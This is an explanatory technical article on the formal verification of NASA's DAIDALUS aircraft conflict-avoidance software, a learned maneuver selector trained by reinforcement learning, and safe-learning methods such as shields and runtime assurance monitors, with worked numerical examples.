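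NASA uses a method called MINERVA to compare the DAIDALUS program with its PVS model. Developers run both on the same test cases and check that the outputs agree to a set precision. Software generates these cases automatically, according to Muñoz's 2015 slides. So when Muñoz, Narkawicz and colleagues describe the DAIDALUS software as verified against the formal models, they are relying on a comparison of outputs, not on a proof about every line of code. This comparison can catch translation errors only if they affect the outputs for the test cases.

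Rounding is one reason the code and the model may disagree. PVS works with exact real numbers, whereas Java and C++ keep a limited number of digits. In an example Butler and colleagues give from the calculation of edges, a path exactly touches the protected zone, so the quantity under the square root in the quadratic formula should be zero. Rounding can make it slightly negative, and the program then finds no solution and misses an edge. Engineers usually assume that errors in the sensor data are much larger than rounding errors. Butler and colleagues accept this as standard practice but wanted a formal statement that covers both kinds of error.

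NASA has since built tools for the rounding problem. PRECiSA calculates a bound on the accumulated error and identifies where rounding could make a program take the wrong branch. ReFlow generates C code from a specification in real numbers, along with proofs about the code's error. Dutle says both tools came out of NASA's work on another algorithm, which aircraft use to compress the positions they broadcast. For DAIDALUS, he names MINERVA as the link between the model and the code.

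### The assumptions

If one of the assumptions below fails, a maneuver may still be safe, but the proof no longer shows that it is.

| Assumption | What breaks it |
|---|---|
| Intruders keep their course and speed | An intruder turns, climbs, descends or changes speed |
| Positions and velocities are accurate | Sensor errors or wrong position reports |
| The ownship flies as modelled | A late response, or a slower turn than the configuration file specifies |
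| Only one dimension changes | A turn combined with a change of speed or altitude |
| Only the time until the lookahead limit counts | A conflict that begins later |

All the results also require that the sensors have detected the intruder in the first place.

Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dowek consider straight-line prediction valid for short lookahead times, typically less than five minutes, but a small change in speed can make the prediction wrong much sooner. In the crossing encounter, either drone can avoid a conflict by slowing from 10 to 7 m/s if the other holds its speed. If only the ownship slows, the intruder will pass first at a distance of about 25 metres. If both slow at the same moment, they will reach the crossing point together after 14.3 seconds and collide.

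Combining two safe maneuvers can also create a conflict. With instant changes, the ownship could safely turn left by 17 degrees at 10 m/s, passing the intruder at about 21 metres. It could also safely slow to 7 m/s while still flying east. If it turns and slows down, it passes within about 12 metres, inside the 20-metre disc. The turn alone would take it past the crossing before the intruder, while slowing down alone would let the intruder go first, so the two changes partly cancel out. A selector that takes a track from one range and a speed from another has no guarantee for the combination, even if every assumption about the intruder and the sensors holds.

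Unlike the other assumptions, the lookahead limit can matter even when nothing unexpected happens. A maneuver that is conflict-free for 60 seconds may lead to a conflict after 61. The consequences depend on how choosing that maneuver affects the selector's later choices.

### Allowing for inaccurate positions and velocities

The usual remedy for inaccurate data is to keep the aircraft further apart than necessary. Herencia-Zapana, Jeannin and Muñoz, in *Formal Verification of Safety Buffers for State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution*, calculated how much further, for an intruder surrounded by a circle of radius D. If ε_s is the largest possible error in relative position and ε_v the largest possible error in relative velocity, a program can treat its measurements as exact and still guarantee a real distance of D, provided that it adds to D a buffer of

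ψ = ε_s + T ε_v

Velocity errors matter more than position errors because their effect grows with time. Herencia-Zapana and colleagues give an example in which each aircraft has errors of 10 feet in position, 3 degrees in track and 5 knots in ground speed. For two aircraft flying at 200 knots, their formulas give a relative velocity error of about 23 knots. With a lookahead time of one minute, the buffer is about 2,400 feet, of which only 20 feet come from the position errors. With a lookahead time of five minutes, the buffer is almost 2 nautical miles.

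A larger buffer leaves fewer conflict-free maneuvers. The table shows the conflict-free values for the crossing encounter when each drone's position may be wrong by 2 metres and its velocity by 0.2 m/s. The values come from the same formula and assume instant changes.

| Lookahead time | Buffer | Conflict-free turns | Conflict-free speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors, 15 s | None | More than 16.3° | Below 7.5 or above 13.3 m/s |
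| 15 s | 10 m | More than 24.5° | Below 6.4 or above 15.5 m/s |
| 60 s | 28 m | More than 39.7° | Below 4.7 or above 21.3 m/s |

A drone limited to speeds of 5 to 15 m/s would have no conflict-free speed in the last case, so it would have to turn or change altitude.

DAIDALUS version 2 handles uncertainty in more detail, as Narkawicz and colleagues describe in their paper on sensor uncertainty mitigation. Sensors such as radar often report standard deviations for their measurements. The software multiplies these by configurable factors to set limits on the position and velocity errors, then works out how the errors could affect each part of the well-clear test. Narkawicz and colleagues proved that if the real errors are within the limits and the real aircraft would lose well clear, the algorithm reports it from the measured values. The theorem still assumes straight flight, but it assumes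 only that the errors are within the limits, rather than that the data are exact.

The software can use a smaller factor to set the limit on horizontal velocity error for distant intruders, because a slight velocity error over a long distance would otherwise produce a huge area of possible positions. This avoids many unnecessary alerts, but it also makes a distant intruder's real error more likely to exceed the limit, in which case the theorem does not apply. Narkawicz and colleagues left the final settings to later tuning.

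They also built an alternative that reports a loss of well clear whenever its probability may exceed a set threshold. It uses Cantelli's inequality, which makes the method cautious because the inequality holds for every probability distribution with a known mean and variance. Limiting the chance of a large error in one direction to 5 percent requires a margin of √(1/0.05 − 1), or about 4.4 standard deviations. About 1.6 would be enough if the errors were known to be normally distributed. When the developers published the two methods, they had translated both into code by hand and still planned to compare the code with the PVS model.

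Neither method helps much when a position report is completely wrong. A standard deviation describes ordinary measurement noise and does not indicate such an error. Dutle explains that under earlier requirements for the compressed position broadcasts, a receiver could place an aircraft hundreds of miles from its real position. NASA's researchers found the faulty requirements by modelling the algorithm in PVS.

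### An encounter with falling debris

Accurate data do not help if an object does not fly straight. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) used DAIDALUS to guide a simulated aircraft at an altitude of 10 km through falling fragments of a spacecraft. They treated each airborne fragment as an intruder, updated the data every second, and set protection thresholds of 2 km horizontally and 500 metres vertically.

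DAIDALUS's heading guidance turned the aircraft, but fragments still came within the thresholds at some of the times checked. The simulation supplied exact positions and velocities, so sensor error cannot be the reason. A likely cause is that light fragments slow down sharply and drift with the wind, whereas DAIDALUS predicts that each fragment will continue in a straight line at its current speed. Grosvenor and colleagues did not test this explanation separately, and it is also possible that no heading was free of conflict with the fragments.

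A second program screened possible turns against forecasts of the fragments' curved paths, with DAIDALUS monitoring the result, and avoided the violations. But it had access to the fragments' actual future trajectories, which no real aircraft would have, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much a realistic forecast would help.

The researchers constructed this single encounter for the demonstration, so it can't be used to estimate how often DAIDALUS guidance would fail with debris, let alone with ordinary aircraft, which usually fly much straighter. It also doesn't contradict the proofs, because the fragments did not move as the proofs assume.

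## How did NASA train a network to choose among verified maneuvers?

DAIDALUS has no rule for choosing among a turn, a change of speed and a climb. Balachandran and colleagues presented a small neural network that makes this choice at the 2019 Digital Avionics Systems Conference. They trained it in simulation to keep a drone well clear of one intruder with as little deviation from its route as possible.

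### What goes into the network and what comes out

The network receives six numbers, which give the intruder's position and velocity relative to the ownship in three dimensions. They pass through two hidden layers of 20 units each. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant called a bias, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The last layer has four outputs, one each for track, ground speed, altitude and vertical speed.

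| Connection | Weights | Biases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs to first hidden layer | 6 × 20 = 120 | 20 | 140 |
| First to second hidden layer | 20 × 20 = 400 | 20 | 420 |
| Second hidden layer to outputs | 20 × 4 = 80 | 4 | 84 |

Training therefore has to set 644 numbers, which is very few for a neural network.

A function called softmax turns the four output scores into probabilities that add up to 1. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all four. If the scores were 2 for speed, 1 for altitude, 0 for track and −1 for vertical speed, the probabilities would be about 64, 24, 9 and 3 percent. During training, the program draws one type of maneuver at random according to these probabilities. Any type can be drawn, because softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero. Balachandran and colleagues do not state whether a drone in service would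 also draw at random or always take the most probable type.

The network picks only the type of maneuver, and DAIDALUS supplies the value. If DAIDALUS requires a left turn of more than 16 degrees, the network cannot choose a 12-degree left turn.

However, the network does not receive the bands, so it has no direct information about which dimensions still contain a conflict-free value. Its inputs also leave out the destination, geofences, other intruders and the ownship's own velocity. In the encounters Balachandran and colleagues describe, the ownship always flies east. Their formulas subtract one aircraft's position and velocity from the other's without rotating the result to match the ownship's direction. Unless the software rotates it elsewhere, the same encounter on a northbound flight would produce a different set of six numbers, possibly unlike any in training.

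### How the training works

In each simulated encounter, the ownship flies straight from waypoint A to waypoint B, passing a point O on the way. The program places the intruder so that it will be at a point P when the ownship reaches O. P is always close enough to O for the two aircraft to lose well clear if neither maneuvers. For this demonstration, the well-clear volume was a cylinder with a radius of 20 metres and a height of 5 metres.

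The encounters differ in the intruder's heading ψ and the intercept distance y_p, which is the distance from O to P. An intercept distance of zero means a direct collision. At a heading of 90 degrees, the intruder flies in the same direction as the ownship, and at 270 degrees it comes from straight ahead.

A trial runs as follows:

1. The program samples a heading and an intercept distance and starts the flight.
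2. When DAIDALUS predicts a conflict, the network computes the four probabilities and the program draws a type of maneuver.
3. ICAROUS flies the maneuver, and the trial continues until the ownship reaches B or runs out of time.
4. The program calculates one reward for the whole trial.

After a batch of trials, the program adjusts the weights and starts the next batch. The reward is

R = −2000 × (worst severity of loss of well clear) − 1000 × (largest path deviation) + 1000 × (1 if the ownship reached B, otherwise 0)

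The severity is a percentage that combines how far the intruder penetrated the well-clear volume in range, in horizontal miss distance and in height. The path deviation is the sum of the ownship's horizontal and vertical distances from the planned line. Because the reward comes only at the end and the discount factor γ is 1, the reward equals the return that the network is trained to increase.

To turn rewards into weight changes, Balachandran and colleagues minimise

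loss = −Σ aᵢ log(pᵢ) Rᵢ

where aᵢ marks the type chosen in trial *i*, pᵢ is the probability the network had given it, and Rᵢ is the reward. This is a policy-gradient method: it makes a choice more likely after a high reward and less likely after a low one. Suppose all four types start at 25 percent, and a trial with a speed change earns a reward of 1 on some convenient scale. If the program could adjust the four scores directly with a step size of 0.1, it would raise the score for speed by 0.075 and lower each of the others by 0.025. The probability of a speed change would then be 26.9 percent. Over many trials, such small steps favour whichever type earns the most in a given kind of encounter.

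The formula has one action per trial, so training treats each encounter as a single decision with a single result. A real flight, however, may require several decisions in a row.

Training stops when the average reward in a batch exceeds a threshold, whose value Balachandran and colleagues do not report. An average can exceed such a threshold even if a few trials in the batch end in a loss of well clear.

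### A missing unit in the reward

The weights −2000 and −1000 make safety twice as important as staying on the route only if severity and path deviation are on comparable scales, and the paper does not give their units. A severity of 50 percent could enter the formula as 0.5 or as 50. The path deviation is presumably in metres, but the program may have rescaled it.

| If severity runs from | Penalty for the worst possible loss | Path deviation with the same penalty |
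|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 2,000 | 2 m |
| 0 to 100 | 200,000 | 200 m |

With severity from 0 to 1 and deviation in metres, the reward would teach the network to collide with other aircraft. Suppose an intruder approaches head-on at the same altitude. If the ownship stays on its line and flies through the intruder's position, the reward is −2000 for the loss plus 1000 for arriving, a total of −1000. If it climbs 5 metres to avoid the intruder, the reward is −5000 for the deviation plus 1000 for arriving, a total of −4000.

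Balachandran and colleagues report that their network tends to climb or descend in this situation, so they must have expressed severity as a percentage or scaled the deviation down. But even with percentages, a climb of 5 metres lowers the reward as much as a loss of well clear with a severity of 2.5 percent, so a network that maximised this reward would choose a less severe loss over the climb. The trade-off between safety and a shorter detour therefore depends on scaling factors, which the proofs about DAIDALUS do not cover.

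### What the network learned to prefer

Balachandran and colleagues did not train one network for all encounters. They divided the encounters by intercept distance and trained a separate policy for each part, much as autopilot designers use different control settings for different flight conditions. These are the preferences they describe:

| Intercept distance | Intruder heading | Preferred maneuver |
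|---|---|---|
| Under 15 m | 90° to 220° | Speed |
| Under 15 m | 220° to 270° (roughly head-on) | Altitude or vertical speed |
| Over 15 m | Roughly head-on | Track |

Speed changes come first because they keep the ownship on its planned line. If a speed change also avoids a loss of well clear, the trial earns +1000, the highest possible reward.

A speed change works by letting one aircraft pass the crossing point before the other. This helps less the closer the encounter is to head-on. The next table shows the effect for two drones that both fly at 10 m/s and are ten seconds from a direct collision. It uses the 20-metre disc and instant speed changes from the earlier crossing encounter, with a lookahead time of 30 seconds.

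| Intruder heading | Conflict-free speeds |
|---|---|
| 180° (right-angle crossing) | Below 7.5 or above 13.3 m/s |
| 220° | Below 6.2 or above 16.2 m/s |
| 250° | Below 2.7 or above 37.5 m/s |
| 260° | None |

At a heading of 260 degrees, even stopping does not help, because the intruder would still pass within about 17 metres. If the ownship cannot fly slower than 5 m/s, slowing down becomes ineffective at about 235 degrees. The network's switch at 220 degrees is therefore plausible, but Balachandran and colleagues do not give the speeds and limits needed to check it.

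When speed changes fail, the reward favours the smallest detour. Balachandran and colleagues use this to explain the other two preferences, but they don't explain why they set the threshold at 15 metres. The reason may be geometric. If P lies directly to one side of the ownship's route, a head-on intruder passes at a distance of y_p, and the ownship must move another 20 − y_p metres sideways to stay outside the cylinder. A climb takes 5 metres whatever the intercept distance, provided that the cylinder's height is the vertical separation required. The two detours are therefore equal when y_p is 15 metres. On a direct collision course, the ownship would have to move 20 metres sideways, so climbing is better, whereas at an intercept distance of 18 metres it would have to move only 2 metres sideways.

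The network's preferences are therefore specific to this cylinder. In the earlier ICAROUS flight tests, the cylinder was 12 metres in radius and 100 metres high, so a 12-metre sideways detour would always have been shorter than a climb. Balachandran and colleagues acknowledge that the policy depends on the well-clear settings and should suit the aircraft and its mission. If an operator changed the settings without retraining the network, DAIDALUS would compute new values for each maneuver, but the network's preferences would stay the same. It might then choose a 100-metre climb when a small turn would have been enough.

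### How strong the evidence is

The published results are maps showing which maneuver the policies select for each combination of heading and intercept distance. Balachandran and colleagues call these results preliminary and describe the choices as sensible and consistent with the reward. The maps support that description, but they don't show how well the drone flew. The paper does not report how many trials ended in a loss of well clear, how far the drone deviated on average, or how the policies performed on encounters not used in training.

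The experiment also has no baseline. The obvious one was the fixed default that ICAROUS already used, but a better test might have been a short hand-written rule that changes speed if that avoids the conflict and otherwise takes the smallest detour. Such a rule would reproduce all the preferences in the table above, and an engineer could read it. A network may be worth training when encounters vary in too many ways for a person to write good rules, but an experiment that varies two quantities with one intruder can't show this. Balachandran and colleagues write that handling more intruders is possible but can take a lot of computation.

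Consiglio and colleagues, an overlapping NASA team, did publish counts for the version of ICAROUS that avoids traffic only by turning. In 42 flight-test runs, their octocopter stayed well clear in all 16 encounters with another drone but lost well clear in 16 of 26 encounters with a crewed airplane. They attribute 15 of these losses to test-site limits and unsuitable settings. In some of those runs, the drone started too close to the boundary or was already inside it. A comparison with learned selection would need counts like these, but we can't tell from them whether learned selection would have done better because the two studies used different encounters and well-clear distances.

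### Choosing a type with no safe value

The head-on encounters reveal a gap in the argument that the selector cannot affect safety. In some of them, the ground-speed dimension is saturated, and Balachandran and colleagues describe the intruder entering the well-clear volume whatever speed change the maneuver prescribes. It seems that the network could still choose speed, and that the simulated drone then lost well clear. They do not explain which speed the drone flew in such trials, though it may have come from a recovery band.

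The penalties made the network less likely to choose speed changes in head-on encounters but did not rule them out. If a trained network still gave speed changes a probability of 1 percent, and the software picked a maneuver type at random according to the network's probabilities, the drone would change speed in about one head-on encounter in a hundred. Always picking the most probable type would prevent this, but the network could still rank the types wrongly in an encounter unlike those in training.

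Consiglio and colleagues recorded a real case of the same problem with a fixed rule, in the only loss of well clear that they did not attribute to the test conditions. Their octocopter was supposed to fly at 10 m/s but slowed to 0.53 m/s while a crewed airplane approached at 54.5 m/s. When ICAROUS first computed guidance, 21 seconds before the closest approach, the aircraft were 1,147 metres apart and no turn would have kept the drone well clear because it was moving too slowly. DAIDALUS did find speed and vertical maneuvers, but the decision logic could not yet use them. The drone slowly accelerated, and ICAROUS found a usable turn only 16 seconds before the closest approach. The airplane passed at 231 metres, closer than the shortest well-clear distance in the tests, about 305 metres.

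A selector that could switch to another type of maneuver might have prevented this, but it isn't clear that the learned one would have. The only velocity among its inputs is the relative velocity, which was about 55 m/s. A drone flying normally at 10 m/s toward an airplane approaching at 45 m/s would produce the same six numbers, even though it could still turn away, so the network has to produce the same output in both situations. DAIDALUS would compute different bands for the two situations, but the network doesn't receive them.

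The software could close most of this gap with a simple filter that removes every maneuver type without a conflict-free value and rescales the remaining probabilities before the selector chooses. In the earlier example, with speed removed, altitude would rise from 24 to 67 percent, track from 9 to 24 percent and vertical speed from 3 to 9 percent. Even a badly trained selector could then pick only a type for which DAIDALUS had found a conflict-free value. Balachandran and colleagues do not describe such a filter, and their account of the head-on trials suggests that they trained without one. If all four dimensions were saturated, the filter would leave nothing to choose, and only recovery guidance would remain.

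### The claim and the warning

In the paper's introduction, Balachandran and colleagues claim that learned selection ensures the safety of the aircraft. In the conclusion, they claim only that the method preserves the formal properties of "each resolution", their term for a maneuver. The narrower claim is easier to defend because it concerns one maneuver at a time, but it still requires that the maneuver come from a conflict-free range.

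They also write that the selected maneuver satisfies the specified mission constraints. Their design does not support this claim in general, because neither DAIDALUS nor the network accounts for geofences or obstacles. The reward covers only path deviation and arrival, and a short detour may still cross a geofence.

The warning that an optimising selector might not converge is compatible with the narrower claim. Each maneuver can be conflict-free even if the selector fails to settle on one, because the proof covers the value that DAIDALUS computes, not how often the selector switches maneuvers. The experiment does not show how likely this is, since the training formula records only one choice per encounter.

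### What happened after 2019

NASA does not seem to have made the learned selector part of ICAROUS. NASA's user guide still describes avoiding traffic by changing track. The project's code page, NASA's *Independent Configurable Architecture for Reliable Operations of Unmanned Systems (ICAROUS)*, lists version 2.2.6, from January 2022, as the current release and does not mention a learned selector. The publication list in NASA's *Detect and AvoID Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems (DAIDALUS)* does not include the 2019 study or a follow-up, but its newest entry is from 2020, so it is weak evidence about later work.

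Other NASA researchers have continued to apply reinforcement learning to keeping aircraft apart. *Simulation Framework for Tactical Separation Assurance Service using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Yarramreddy, De Alvear Cardenas and colleagues, describes work at NASA's Ames Research Center. None of the 2019 authors took part, so it is a separate project.

Muñoz, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, later worked with Humphrey on verifying the hand-written decision logic of ICAROUS. *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft* (Humphrey and Muñoz, 2024) describes this logic as a set of state machines. Each task, such as taking off or landing, has an activation condition and a priority, and only the active task with the highest priority runs. Humphrey and Muñoz modelled part of this logic in Spin, a program that explores every behaviour of a finite-state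 model and returns an example if one breaks a requirement.

Even these simple rules contained mistakes. In the first version of the model, the software did not register after takeoff that the flight had begun, so it never started the flight plan. After Humphrey and Muñoz corrected this, it sent the same flight plan repeatedly. They fixed that and then found that the landing task could interrupt the flight-plan task without letting it shut down properly. Their final model met the requirements they checked, but it left out the module that monitors traffic, so it does not cover the choice of avoidance maneuver.

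## Which guarantees hold whatever does the choosing?

A guarantee that covers every maneuver on a list still holds after someone picks one of them. Let *s* be the current state, meaning the positions and velocities of all the aircraft, and let B(s) be the maneuvers that DAIDALUS labels conflict-free in that state. Under the assumptions described above, NASA's researchers proved a statement of this form:

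For every state *s* and every maneuver *m* in B(s), flying *m* causes no loss of well clear before the lookahead time.

If a selector always picks from B(s), this statement applies to every pick, whether the selector is a pilot, a fixed rule, a neural network or a random number generator.

The proof holds for any selector because it covers even the worst choice from the list. A selector may base its decision on the weather, a camera image or its memory of earlier encounters. Its designers may have trained it badly or even sabotaged it, but a conflict-free maneuver stays conflict-free whatever the reason for choosing it. Engineers can therefore retrain or replace a selector without new proofs.

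A guarantee holds for every selector only if it holds for every maneuver in B(s), the list the selector chooses from. DAIDALUS does not account for geofences, so a maneuver chosen from B(s) may cross one. If a second verified program first removed the maneuvers that cross a geofence, no selector could choose one, though it would have fewer maneuvers to choose from.

### What the argument assumes

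The argument applies to a real aircraft only if the list is up to date and not empty, something restricts the selector to it, and the aircraft flies the maneuver that the selector chose. The programs involved must also detect when DAIDALUS provides no maneuver.

A list of conflict-free values can easily be empty. In the crossing encounter between two drones described earlier, the conflict-free speeds are below 7.5 m/s and above 13.3 m/s, so a drone that can fly only between 8 and 13 m/s has none. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) suggests lowering the safety requirement in such cases, if possible. DAIDALUS does this when it computes recovery bands. If a program puts recovery values on the same list as conflict-free ones, only the weaker guarantee applies to the selector's choices, because it might pick a recovery value every time.

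Training alone cannot ensure that a selector chooses only maneuvers on the list, so a separate program has to enforce this, and it has to run after every other program that can alter the command. For example, suppose the selector chooses a right turn of 20 degrees in the crossing encounter, and a later program reduces it to 15 degrees to avoid a building. If turns are instant, the original turn is conflict-free but the reduced one is not.

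The list also goes out of date quickly. If the ownship speeds up to 13.33 m/s immediately, it passes 20 metres from the intruder, at the edge of the protected disc. A one-second delay reduces that distance to 18 metres, and a two-second delay reduces it to 16 metres. For each type of maneuver, DAIDALUS can report how long the ownship can wait and still avoid a loss of well clear.

Old traffic reports are a related problem. When a sensor is slow, the program that calls DAIDALUS may resubmit an intruder's previous report, and under NASA's manual that program must determine whether the intruder is still relevant. *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (Nelson, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2026) instead sets a maximum age for data on neighbouring drones. Its drone takes requests by voice, gesture or screen, and blocks a request if its data on a neighbour are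 older than that limit.

Special return values can also lead to a command that isn't on the list. If the drone in the crossing encounter can fly no faster than 13 m/s, DAIDALUS's directive guidance returns infinity for speeding up. A program that trims every command to the drone's limits would turn this into 13 m/s. At that speed, the drones pass about 18 metres apart, inside the disc.

If the ownship is not in conflict, the guidance returns NaN ("not a number"), which is harder to catch because it is neither greater nor less than any number. NaN passes a check that rejects speeds below the minimum or above the maximum, but fails one that accepts only speeds between the two. NASA's manual also warns that DAIDALUS fails silently when given invalid parameters and returns invalid values, so the calling program has to test for them.

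### How safe values combine into an unsafe maneuver

As in the earlier example of turning left while slowing down, two safe changes can partly cancel out. A selector can therefore leave the verified set even if every number it outputs lies in a conflict-free range. In the crossing encounter, with instant changes, the ownship can safely speed up to 14 m/s or turn right by 20 degrees. If it does both, its velocity relative to the intruder is

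(14 cos 20°, −14 sin 20° − 10) = (13.16, −14.79)

and it passes the intruder at a distance of

100 × |13.16 − 14.79| / √(13.16² + 14.79²) ≈ 8 m

| Maneuver | Miss distance |
|---|---|
| Speed up to 14 m/s | 23 m |
| Turn right by 20° | 25 m |
| Both together | 8 m |

A program that checked only the track against the track bands and the speed against the speed bands would approve the combined maneuver, so it also has to check that only one quantity changes. The ownship can still change its speed and then its track, because DAIDALUS computes new track bands once the ownship is flying at 14 m/s.

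Averaging causes a similar problem within one dimension. Suppose engineers train a network to output a speed directly, using examples in which some pilots slowed to 7 m/s and others sped up to 14 m/s. The network may learn to output roughly the average, 10.5 m/s, at which the drones pass about 3 metres apart. Both groups of pilots were right, but the speeds between the two they chose lie in the conflict band.

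NASA's network avoids both problems because it chooses a single type of maneuver and DAIDALUS supplies the value. Designers who want finer control, such as combining a turn with a climb, would need ranges computed for the combination.

### Masking, projection and replacement

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, divide the methods for keeping a learned controller within a safe set into three kinds:

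- Masking removes unsafe actions before the controller chooses.
- Projection changes an unsafe action to the nearest safe one.
- Replacement substitutes a safe action that need not resemble the original.

Suppose a drone in the crossing encounter can fly at 5 to 15 m/s and its selector chooses 11 m/s, which is in the conflict band.

| Method | Resulting speed | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|
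| Masking | The selector cannot propose 11 m/s | The set of safe speeds, before the choice |
| Projection | 13.3 m/s | A measure of distance between actions |
| Replacement | Any safe speed, such as 6 m/s | One safe action |

Masking is simple when there are only a few options, as with the filter proposed above for NASA's network, which removes saturated types of maneuver. It is harder with a continuous quantity such as speed. Krasowski and colleagues compress the controller's whole output range into the safe range, but their formula requires both ranges to have the same centre. Here the centre is 10 m/s, the speed at which the drones collide. A designer could avoid this problem by having the network choose a band of speeds first and then a speed within it.

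Projection works well within one dimension, but a selector that also compares turns with speed changes needs a common scale for degrees and metres per second. Replacement can substitute either a random safe action or the output of a fixed failsafe controller. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the failsafe controller is the only feasible option when computing the whole safe set takes too long.

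Nelson and colleagues use a method close to projection. Their drone shortens an unsafe request along its original path until the movement is safe, and rejects the request if no length works. This method suits a hovering drone that moves at most a metre at a time, because the drone can usually stay where it is. The method would fail in the crossing encounter, where an unsafe 15-degree turn becomes safe only if the drone turns further.

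If implemented correctly, the three methods give the same guarantee for a single choice, but they affect learning differently. If a program replaces the network's speed change with a climb, the reward results from the climb. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the action the system carried out, but Krasowski and colleagues point out that this suits algorithms that can learn from actions their current policy did not choose. NASA's training formula doesn't suit this approach, because it raises or lowers the probability of the maneuver type the network drew. Masking avoids the problem because the drone flies the maneuver the network chose.

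### Formal results for learning systems

Fulton and Platzer proved a version of the any-selector argument for reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018). They start with a verified controller that permits several actions in each situation. In their example, a car following another may drop back at any time, but it may close the gap only if it could still avoid a collision afterwards. Always dropping back would be safe, but the car would lose the one ahead. The proof establishes which actions are safe, and the learner has to find out which of them work best.

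Fulton and Platzer use a tool called ModelPlex to derive two checks from the verified model, along with proofs that the checks are correct. The controller monitor tests whether the verified controller could have chosen a proposed action. The model monitor tests whether the car's last movement agreed with the equations used in the proof. As long as the car's movement agrees with those equations, the learner may choose only actions that pass the controller monitor.

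Fulton and Platzer prove that if the environment behaves as modelled, the learner stays safe even while it is still learning. The theorem does not depend on how the learner chooses or updates its policy, so it applies to any reinforcement learning algorithm. They extend the result to the finished policy if a known safe fallback is available. In their formal treatment, the learning process ends if no action is permitted, which is not an option for an aircraft in flight.

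The theorem depends on an accurate model. In Fulton and Platzer's simulations, the monitored learner never crashed when the model was accurate, but it crashed from a few starting positions after they added random jolts.

DAIDALUS has no counterpart to the model monitor because it keeps no earlier aircraft states. B(s) adapts after an intruder turns, but DAIDALUS does not record that its last prediction was wrong. The calling program could detect the error by comparing each reported position with the one predicted from the previous report. Fulton and Platzer let the learner try any action once the model has failed, since the proof no longer gives a reason to prefer the verified actions. For an aircraft, a fixed fallback seems easier to justify because engineers can test it in advance.

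Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues published a related method, shielding, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, also in 2018. Their shield is a program that watches the learner's actions and corrects only those that could endanger safety. They compute it in advance from a safety requirement and a simplified model of the environment. To do this, they treat the problem as a game in which the environment makes the worst moves the model allows, and the shield must keep the system in states from which it can always avoid an unsafe state.

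One of their examples is a tank that holds 100 litres. Each second that its valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in and 0 to 1 litre flows out. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. If the controller opens it at 95 litres, the level could rise by 6 litres before the controller can close it again, and overflow the tank. A shield would therefore block this action, although a check of only the next two seconds would not reveal the problem.

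*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) groups shielding with Fulton and Platzer's method under the name formally constrained reinforcement learning. Könighofer and colleagues describe a standard way to compute a shield. The computation starts with the set of unsafe states and repeatedly adds every state from which the environment can force the system into the set, until there are none left to add. Current methods can handle billions of states, but they caution that real applications may need far more. They also stress that the guarantee is relative to the model. If the model leaves out something that matters for safety, the shield cannot protect against it.

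In these frameworks, a safe action must meet a stricter requirement than a conflict-free maneuver. Krasowski and colleagues require that every state an action may lead to is safe and offers at least one safe action, up to the end of the task. A system that starts with a safe action can therefore always find another. DAIDALUS checks each maneuver only until the lookahead time, and its proofs do not guarantee that the next B(s) will be nonempty.

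Some shields limit the probability of harm instead of excluding it, and their guarantees may not hold for every selector. Könighofer and colleagues describe a system whose risk of failure over four steps must be at most 10 percent. At each step, it can take action A, which has no risk, or action B, which has a 10 percent chance of failure. Taking B once is acceptable if the system takes A at every later step. But if a shield permits B at every step for this reason, a selector that always chooses B raises the risk of failure to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent.

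### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance lets the untrusted program control the aircraft directly until a monitor finds that a condition no longer holds, and then a trusted controller takes over. The usual form is the simplex architecture. This approach doesn't require a list of safe maneuvers, but the trusted controller must always be able to recover from the point of handover.

NASA researchers, including Muñoz and Dutle, have verified this architecture with the theorem prover PVS. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (Slagel, White and colleagues, 2024) gives a general rule that reduces the safety of the whole system to three statements. In these statements, *S* is the safety property, *M* is the condition the monitor checks, and *G* is a condition under which the trusted controller can take over safely.

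1. At the start, *S* holds, and so does *M* or *G*.
2. While the untrusted controller flies under monitoring, *S* continues to hold, and whenever *M* fails, *G* holds.
3. If the trusted controller takes over when *G* holds, *S* holds for as long as it flies.

The same group explains *G* with a simpler example in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance* (Slagel, White and colleagues, 2024). A vehicle must stop before it gets too close to a wall. For *G*, they require that the vehicle has covered no more than half the available distance and is slow enough to brake within the other half. If the available distance is 100 metres and the vehicle can brake at 2 m/s², its speed must not exceed 14.1 m/s, because at that speed it needs 50 metres to stop.

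The untrusted controller can be a neural network that nobody has analysed, but the examples still assume limits on its speed or acceleration. The proofs also limit the time between checks, because the vehicle keeps moving after the monitor last looked. In one of the drone examples, an intruder approaches from straight ahead in a narrow corridor, and the trusted controller moves the ownship sideways. If *D* is the required distance, V_max the highest speed of either drone, *A* the sideways acceleration and τ the longest time between checks, the trusted controller must take over before the gap shrinks to

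D + 2V_max (τ + √(2D/A))

With a required distance of 20 metres, speeds of up to 10 m/s and an acceleration of 2 m/s², the sidestep takes about 4.5 seconds. The handover distance is about 111 metres if the monitor checks ten times a second, or about 129 metres if it checks once a second.

Slagel and colleagues also prove that a fixed-wing aircraft stays inside a circular area. They leave a warning ring around the part where the untrusted controller may fly. The ring is wide enough for the distance the aircraft can cover between two checks plus the diameter of its widest turn. The untrusted controller can resume once the trusted one has brought the aircraft back.

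ICAROUS already uses a similar arrangement when it overrides the mission's commands during a conflict and returns control afterwards. To apply NASA's rule to ICAROUS, engineers would have to prove the third statement for DAIDALUS and the selector together. The proof for a single maneuver is not enough, because the trusted controller must keep the aircraft safe the whole time it is in control.

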